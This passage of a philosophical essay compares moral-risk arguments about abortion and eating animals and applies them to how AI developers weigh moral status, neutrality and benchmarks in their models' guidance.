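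Other philosophers think that May overlooks reasons to compromise. *On the possibility of principled moral compromise* (2013) argues that compromising can acknowledge our own limits and show respect for people who seem to reason as well as we do. Andersen, in *What does morality require when we disagree?*, argues that people have a principled reason to accept democratic decisions they disagree with. Disagreement can therefore change which policy is right, all things considered, so there can also be a principled reason to compromise.

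These arguments are most convincing when people give up something of their own. Kirshner (2018) warns against treating political compromises like those between friends or spouses, who usually care deeply about everyone their agreement affects. Two legislators who settle on a twelve-week abortion limit may show each other respect, but the women who must live with it took no part in the deal. Pigs also take no part when legislators and farmers agree on the size of a cage.

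### Laws that protect possible victims

Opponents of abortion can reply that laws often burden some people to protect possible victims. Drivers must slow down near a school even when no child is on the road. Rehumanize International (2016), a campaign group, applies this caution to abortion by comparing the mistake of allowing the killing of millions of human beings with that of wrongly forcing women to bear the burdens of pregnancy and parenthood. The group thinks the first mistake is worse and concludes that the law should give the unborn the benefit of the doubt.

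The speed limit comparison has the same weakness as the hunter story, because the driver doubts only whether a child is there, not whether the child has a right to life. Someone who treats the fetus as a possible victim in the same sense as the child assumes part of what is in dispute.

Rehumanize International's argument doesn't depend on this assumption, because it concerns the case where both sides have equally compelling arguments. If each side is equally likely to be right, a ban would pass the test above by 500 to 110, or by 500 to 310 if coercion were half as wrong as killing. But most supporters of abortion rights don't think the chances are even, and a person can admit that a question is difficult while being 90% sure of her answer.

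*The Uncertainty Principle*, by another campaign group, Abort73, goes further and claims that abortion is justified only if people are absolutely certain that it doesn't kill a person. Hardly anyone could meet this standard for killing pigs either, because they would have to be certain that a pig has no right to life. A supporter of abortion rights could just as easily demand certainty before the state forces a woman to stay pregnant. Legislators who had to meet both demands could neither allow nor ban abortion.

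A law can protect a being without treating it as a person. *Why the Right to Elective Abortion Fails Casey's Own Interest Balancing Methodology*, an article in the *Notre Dame Law Review*, argues that the state's interest in protecting a fetus can outweigh the woman's liberty even on terms generally favourable to abortion rights. Legislators can likewise ban cruelty to animals without agreeing on whether a dog has a right to life. But these bans mostly require people to refrain from cruelty, which is a small burden. Few people would let the state force someone to keep a dog alive with her body for months. Anyone who argues for banning abortion without assuming that the fetus has full moral status therefore has to explain why protecting a being of lower or doubtful status can justify such a heavy burden.

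A ban on factory farming is easier to justify than a ban on abortion, because most people already think it wrong to make animals suffer for little benefit, and the people it restricts would still have plenty to eat. A vegetarian can therefore consistently accept that moral risk gives Agnes a reason to continue her pregnancy, oppose a ban on abortion, and support a ban on factory farming. But the vegetarian's own doubts about killing a well-treated pig don't entitle her to stop her neighbours from eating one, any more than Agnes's doubts entitle her to stop other women from having abortions. A legislator who would ban abortion because a fetus might be a person has to explain why doubts about pigs don't also justify a ban on factory farming, which would demand far less of the people it restricts.

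## What the parallel means for AI designers

Companies that build AI systems face a problem much like the legislator's. If a developer trains a chatbot to weigh the interests of some beings and not others, that choice affects conversations with millions of people who had no say in it. A designer who would rather not decide which beings matter may be tempted by precautionary inclusion, which means having the system give at least a little weight to any being that might have moral status.

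In a 2023 paper, the philosophers Jeff Sebo and Robert Long defend a rule of this kind for humans to follow. They argue that people have a duty to extend moral consideration to any being with a non-negligible chance of being conscious, which they take to mean at least one in a thousand. They focus mainly on AI systems, some of which they expect to meet this threshold by 2030. But the rule applies to any being that meets the threshold, so a designer should check what else it would cover.

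### Six beings

Suppose a designer tries the rule "when in doubt, include" on a pig, a shrimp, a ten-week fetus, a frozen embryo, a tree and an AI system. A being is "in" if the system must give its interests some weight, which may be much less than a person's. The designer then requires that the being have a realistic chance of being sentient, and next adds the condition that protecting it must not burden anyone heavily. The last column of the table keeps the burden condition but drops the sentience condition.

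| Being | When in doubt, include | Sentience condition added | Burden condition added too | Burden condition only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | In | In | In | In |
| Shrimp | In | In | In | In |
| Ten-week fetus | In | Out | Out | Usually out |
| Frozen embryo | In | Out | Out | In |
| Tree | In | Out | Out | Often in |
| AI system | In | Disputed | Disputed | In for cheap protections |

All six are on the list at first because the rule counts every doubt, however small and whatever its source. Guerrero's hyper-vigilant person could add bricks. A designer could ignore doubts that hardly anyone shares, which might remove the tree. But this would not help her remove embryos while keeping shrimps, because far more people believe that embryos have a right to life than believe that shrimps do.

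The sentience condition excludes the fetus, the embryo and the tree, but it rests on the uncertain assumption that nothing else, such as being human or having a valuable future, could give a being moral status. It also needs a threshold for the probability of sentience. The earlier examples used illustrative figures of 1% for a ten-week fetus and, in Harry's case, 2% for plants. Both are well above Sebo and Long's threshold of one in a thousand, so that threshold would include the fetus and the tree. To include shrimps and exclude early fetuses, the designer has to set the threshold between their probabilities of sentience.

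Including a being in moral consideration also doesn't settle what anyone owes it. Veit (2026), in *Breaking News*, presents an open letter from 126 academics and professionals who complain that some of Britain's main animal welfare laws still leave out octopuses, crabs and lobsters, although Parliament has recognised them as sentient.

People disagree about whether an AI system has a realistic chance of being sentient. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in a passage quoted by Fortune (2026) that it wants neither to overstate the likelihood that Claude has moral status nor to dismiss it. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, dismisses the possibility. In Mint's *Why AI developers should not create systems trained to claim human attributes*, he argues that feelings arise from the chemistry of living bodies, and that simulating something doesn't make it real, just as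 a computer model of a hurricane produces no wind. But some simulations do reproduce what they simulate. A simulated calculator really adds, so Suleyman still needs to show that feelings can't be reproduced in the same way.

According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic bans ‘cruel’ behaviour against its Claude AI*, Pope Leo XIV has rejected machine consciousness and suggested in a sermon in October 2026 that machines lack a soul. The Catholic argument from doubt protects an embryo because it may have a soul, but it doesn't protect a machine if there is no serious doubt that the machine lacks one. Two people who follow the same rule can therefore protect different beings, because they are uncertain about different ones.

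Suleyman also complains that Anthropic trains Claude to talk as if it had an inner life, which people may then mistake for evidence of one. If he is right, a developer can create the doubt that brings its own product under the rule, which has no close parallel for pigs or embryos. Scientists who made human-pig chimeras would also be creating beings of doubtful status, but by changing the animal's body, not by teaching it to describe its feelings. An AI system that followed the rule would also be judging whether the rule applied to itself.

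The burden condition doesn't exclude the pig or the shrimp, since most people can easily eat something else. Whether it excludes an AI system depends on the protection being proposed. The Straits Times reports that in October 2026 Anthropic banned "sustained and needless" cruelty towards its models, enforced mainly by letting Claude end the conversation. This places very little burden on users. A rule against retraining or switching off a model could be very burdensome, and could be dangerous if the model behaved badly.

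Like the reply from costs, the burden condition alone still protects frozen embryos, and it excludes a fetus only when pregnancy would be a heavy burden. A designer who wants to protect pigs but not embryos therefore has to defend the claim about sentience.

### What developers have written

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which the company published in January 2026 and uses in training, describes the values it wants Claude to have. When a request could cause harm, Claude has to balance values that include privacy, people's autonomy, the protection of vulnerable groups and the "welfare of animals and of all sentient beings." Anthropic says it lists these values in no particular order. It also says Claude should consider harm to non-human beings.

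Anthropic's constitution for Claude gives abortion as an example of a contested political topic. Claude may discuss the arguments, but by default Anthropic wants it to show "professional reticence" about its own opinions on such issues. It should also use neutral terms where possible and give the best case for most viewpoints if asked. Businesses that build products on Claude can change some of these defaults, for example by having it write one-sided material for debate practice.

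The connection with the parallel objection is an inference, since Anthropic presents abortion here as a political controversy, not as a question about moral status. Also, one passage is about what Claude should weigh when it decides what to do, while the other is about whether it should share its opinions. Claude could consider a pig's welfare when planning a menu and still decline to say whether eating pork is wrong. Even so, the list of values mentions animals but not fetuses, though "all sentient beings" would cover a fetus once it could feel.

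Anthropic wants Claude to be reticent, and to represent several perspectives, where people lack an empirical or moral consensus. This standard could justify treating eating animals differently from abortion, but only if Claude applied it to particular claims instead of whole topics. In a 2015 Gallup poll, 32% of Americans said that animals should have the same rights as people to be free from harm and exploitation, and another 62% said that animals deserve some protection, so there is nearly a consensus that animal suffering matters. But people still disagree about whether killing a pig for food is wrong, so on this standard Claude should be as reticent about that question as about abortion.

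Disagreement is a better reason for a company to avoid preaching than for its product to give a possible victim no weight. Matheson thinks disagreement among informed people is what makes caution necessary. If Anthropic leaves fetuses off the list because people disagree about them, it treats disagreement as a reason to set the risk aside. If the reason is instead that early fetuses can't feel, Anthropic is relying on the sentience criterion and could say so.

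The Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants ChatGPT and its other models to behave. The April 2025 version uses a neutral political stance as an example of a default that a model has to reconcile with what a user asks for (OpenAI, 2025). In explaining its approach, OpenAI says it doesn't want its models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, because OpenAI would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level."

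OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version on 29 October 2026. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) lists the spec's five core values as faithfulness to human intent, harm reduction, honesty and transparency, respect for human agency, and care. It adds that objectivity remains one of the firmer defaults. A user can ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one merely because the user seems to want it.

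None of these five headings settles who can be harmed. Engel disagrees with Colb and Dorf about whether an abortion before sentience harms anyone, so a model can't apply "harm reduction" to abortion without taking a side. The term also covers pigs only if animals count morally. Examples could help, but Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the new examples have answers that several considerations already support, so they don't show what a model should do in difficult cases.

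### How models answer

Both companies warn that their models don't always behave as these documents describe. Researchers have built several tests of how language models treat animals. AnimalHarmBench, which Kaņepājs and colleagues published in 2025, has 1,850 questions taken from Reddit post titles and 2,500 that combine 50 kinds of animal with 50 situations. A second language model scores each answer by whether it is likely to increase or reduce harm to animals. Scores differed significantly between models and between kinds of animal.

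In another 2025 project, Jotautaitė and colleagues tested models on 1,003 items about speciesism, or discrimination on the basis of species. The models reliably recognised speciesist statements but rarely judged them wrong. When the researchers asked for longer texts, the models often justified harming farmed animals but refused to justify harming other animals. Compared with human participants, the models expressed slightly less speciesism when asked directly, but more often chose to save one human over several animals.

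But when the researchers described a human and an animal as having equal mental abilities, the models showed no preference for humans. Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that the models may be weighing mental abilities rather than species. If so, this could also affect how they respond to questions about abortion. A model that ranked beings by their current abilities would give an early fetus almost no weight and might put an adult pig above a newborn baby. It would in effect be taking a position on abortion, which its developer might never have intended.

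Answers to questions may also be a poor guide to what a model does when it acts for someone. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) reviews newer tests, including MANTA, which hides animal welfare issues in everyday requests and then pushes back three times to see whether the model keeps its position. But all the tests it reviews score only text, so they don't show whether a model that writes sympathetically about bulls would avoid booking a bullfight when given tools to plan a trip.

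Tests of AI models that involve abortion usually measure political bias. In 2023, Hartmann and colleagues asked ChatGPT to respond to 630 political statements and found that it favoured legal abortion, taxes on flights and limits on rent increases. That model is now very old, and the result may partly reflect the test's format, since Röttger and colleagues later showed that models often give different answers when they don't have to choose from a fixed list.

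Developers now check whether their models treat both sides alike. In November 2025, Anthropic published a test that used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 political topics, with each pair written from opposing points of view. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. These figures come from Claude's developer, newer models have since replaced the ones tested, and the test covered politics in general rather than abortion alone.

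A model does well on AnimalHarmBench by steering people away from harming animals, and well on a test of even-handedness by helping both sides of a debate equally. A developer who trained a model to score highly on both would therefore teach it to side with animals but stay neutral on abortion, perhaps without anyone having decided that this difference was justified.

A fairer comparison would use matched questions. Researchers could ask a model whether a person who is 10% confident that a pig has a right to life should eat pork, and whether a person who is 10% confident that a fetus has a right to life should have an abortion. They could separately vary the burden on the person, the chance of sentience and the person's confidence. If the model's answers still differed when all three were equal, the model would be relying on some other factor.

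### Which political side includes more?

People sometimes picture moral progress as a circle that expands to include more kinds of beings, and assume that progressives are ahead in expanding it. Some evidence supports this for animals. In experiments that Waytz and colleagues published in 2019, American liberals extended more of their moral concern to animals and nature, while conservatives concentrated more of theirs on people close to them. In a 2018 Gallup poll, 11% of liberals and 2% of conservatives said they were vegetarian.

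The pattern reverses for fetuses. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 85% of Democrats and Democratic leaners thought abortion should be legal in all or most cases, compared with 41% of Republicans and Republican leaners. This is an imperfect measure of concern for fetuses, since Thomson's argument for abortion doesn't deny them full moral status. But some of the gap very likely reflects different views about the fetus.

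Researchers can miss this reversal if their surveys leave out fetuses. The scale that Waytz and colleagues used runs outwards from a person's immediate family to all mammals, then to amoebae, trees and rocks, but does not include human fetuses. Replacing amoebae with fetuses might give a different impression of which side has the wider moral circle.

Concern for animals doesn't divide neatly by party either. In 2018, 69% of Florida's voters supported a ban on commercial greyhound racing, the same day the state elected a Republican governor. Charles Camosy wants to protect both fetuses and farmed animals, a wider group than either party usually includes. A designer who adopts the rule "when in doubt, include" because it sounds progressive has probably not considered that it would also cover embryos.

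### What a designer could do

One option is to apply caution uniformly, so that the system gives weight to every being with a serious claim to moral status. Opponents of abortion would then have less reason to suspect that the developer had built its politics into the product. But the system would have to treat a question about abortion clinics as a moral risk, and its caution, like a law, would burden other people. Anthropic warns Claude never to treat an unhelpful answer as automatically safe, and a woman who can't get clear information may have a later and more difficult abortion.

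Lecturing people can do more harm than good, even where the moral case for caution is strong. Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine a thousand people sending the same message, because its answers work more like policies than individual choices. Suppose a thousand diners ask for a steak recipe, the system adds an unrequested paragraph about cows, and ten of them cook something else as a result. On Harry's original figures, each of the ten avoids an expected wrong of 10 and gives up a pleasure of 2, for a total gain of 80. But if the paragraph annoys each of the other 990 by even 0.1, the total loss is 99, which outweighs the gain.

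Now suppose a thousand women ask where they can get an abortion, and a similar paragraph persuades ten of them to continue their pregnancies. In the earlier example of a woman with some confidence in Thomson's argument, the expected wrong of abortion was 40 and the burden of pregnancy was 60, so the ten women would lose 20 each, or 200 in total. If the credence that a fetus has full moral status were 20% instead of 10%, they would gain 200. Neither total includes the distress the paragraph caused the other 990. The policy's value therefore depends heavily on a credence that the developer has chosen for all the women, whatever they themselves believe.

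Alternatively, the developer could state the premise that separates the two cases and defend it. Users would then know what the system assumes, and critics could dispute the premise. But if the premise is that only sentient beings have moral status, many users will reject it. If sentience is the wrong test, the developer's error would affect every conversation and so be much larger than the error of one person who ignores embryos.

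A narrower premise would be easier to defend. The developer could say that its system tries not to cause needless suffering to any being that can probably feel it. This covers pigs and perhaps shrimps, and nearly everyone already accepts it for animals. It gives an early fetus no weight, but it doesn't imply that the fetus has no moral status, because it addresses only suffering, not killing. Its drawback is that it gives the system no reason to object when someone kills a happy pig painlessly. It would also apply to a late fetus that might feel pain, but it would support considering pain relief rather than refusing to help the woman.

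The remaining option is for the system to set out the considerations and give no verdict. A person who asks whether abortion is wrong would hear about the loss of a future, sentience, the burden of pregnancy and moral risk, and would decide for herself. This fits OpenAI's wish not to adjudicate morality and Anthropic's worry that a model that talks to so many people could make their views more alike. To be consistent, the system should respond in the same way when someone asks whether eating meat is wrong.

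No list of considerations is completely neutral, however, because someone has to decide whether to include natural embryo loss or the number of chickens a person eats in a lifetime. Withholding a verdict can also be a way to avoid a hard truth, and few people would want a system to stay neutral about slavery. Anthropic tells Claude that giving deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy is "epistemic cowardice," though it allows Claude to decline to share an opinion. The developer still has to decide which moral questions are open enough to deserve neutrality.

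A system that acts for people sometimes has to choose. If a user asks it to plan a weekend in Seville and doesn't mention bullfights, the system must include one or leave it out. Anthropic holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does uninstructed than for what a user asks it to do, and this distinction can apply in the same way to animals and abortion. The system could leave bullfights out of an itinerary it designs itself, but book a legal one for a user who asks. It could avoid raising abortion with a pregnant woman who only wants advice about nausea, but help her find a clinic if she asks for one.

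This policy won't satisfy people who think the bull or the fetus is a victim whom the user has no right to harm. They can fairly object that following instructions doesn't excuse helping with a serious wrong. But the developer would be giving both groups the same answer, and a vegetarian who wanted the system to refuse to buy a bullfight ticket would have to explain why it should still book an abortion appointment.
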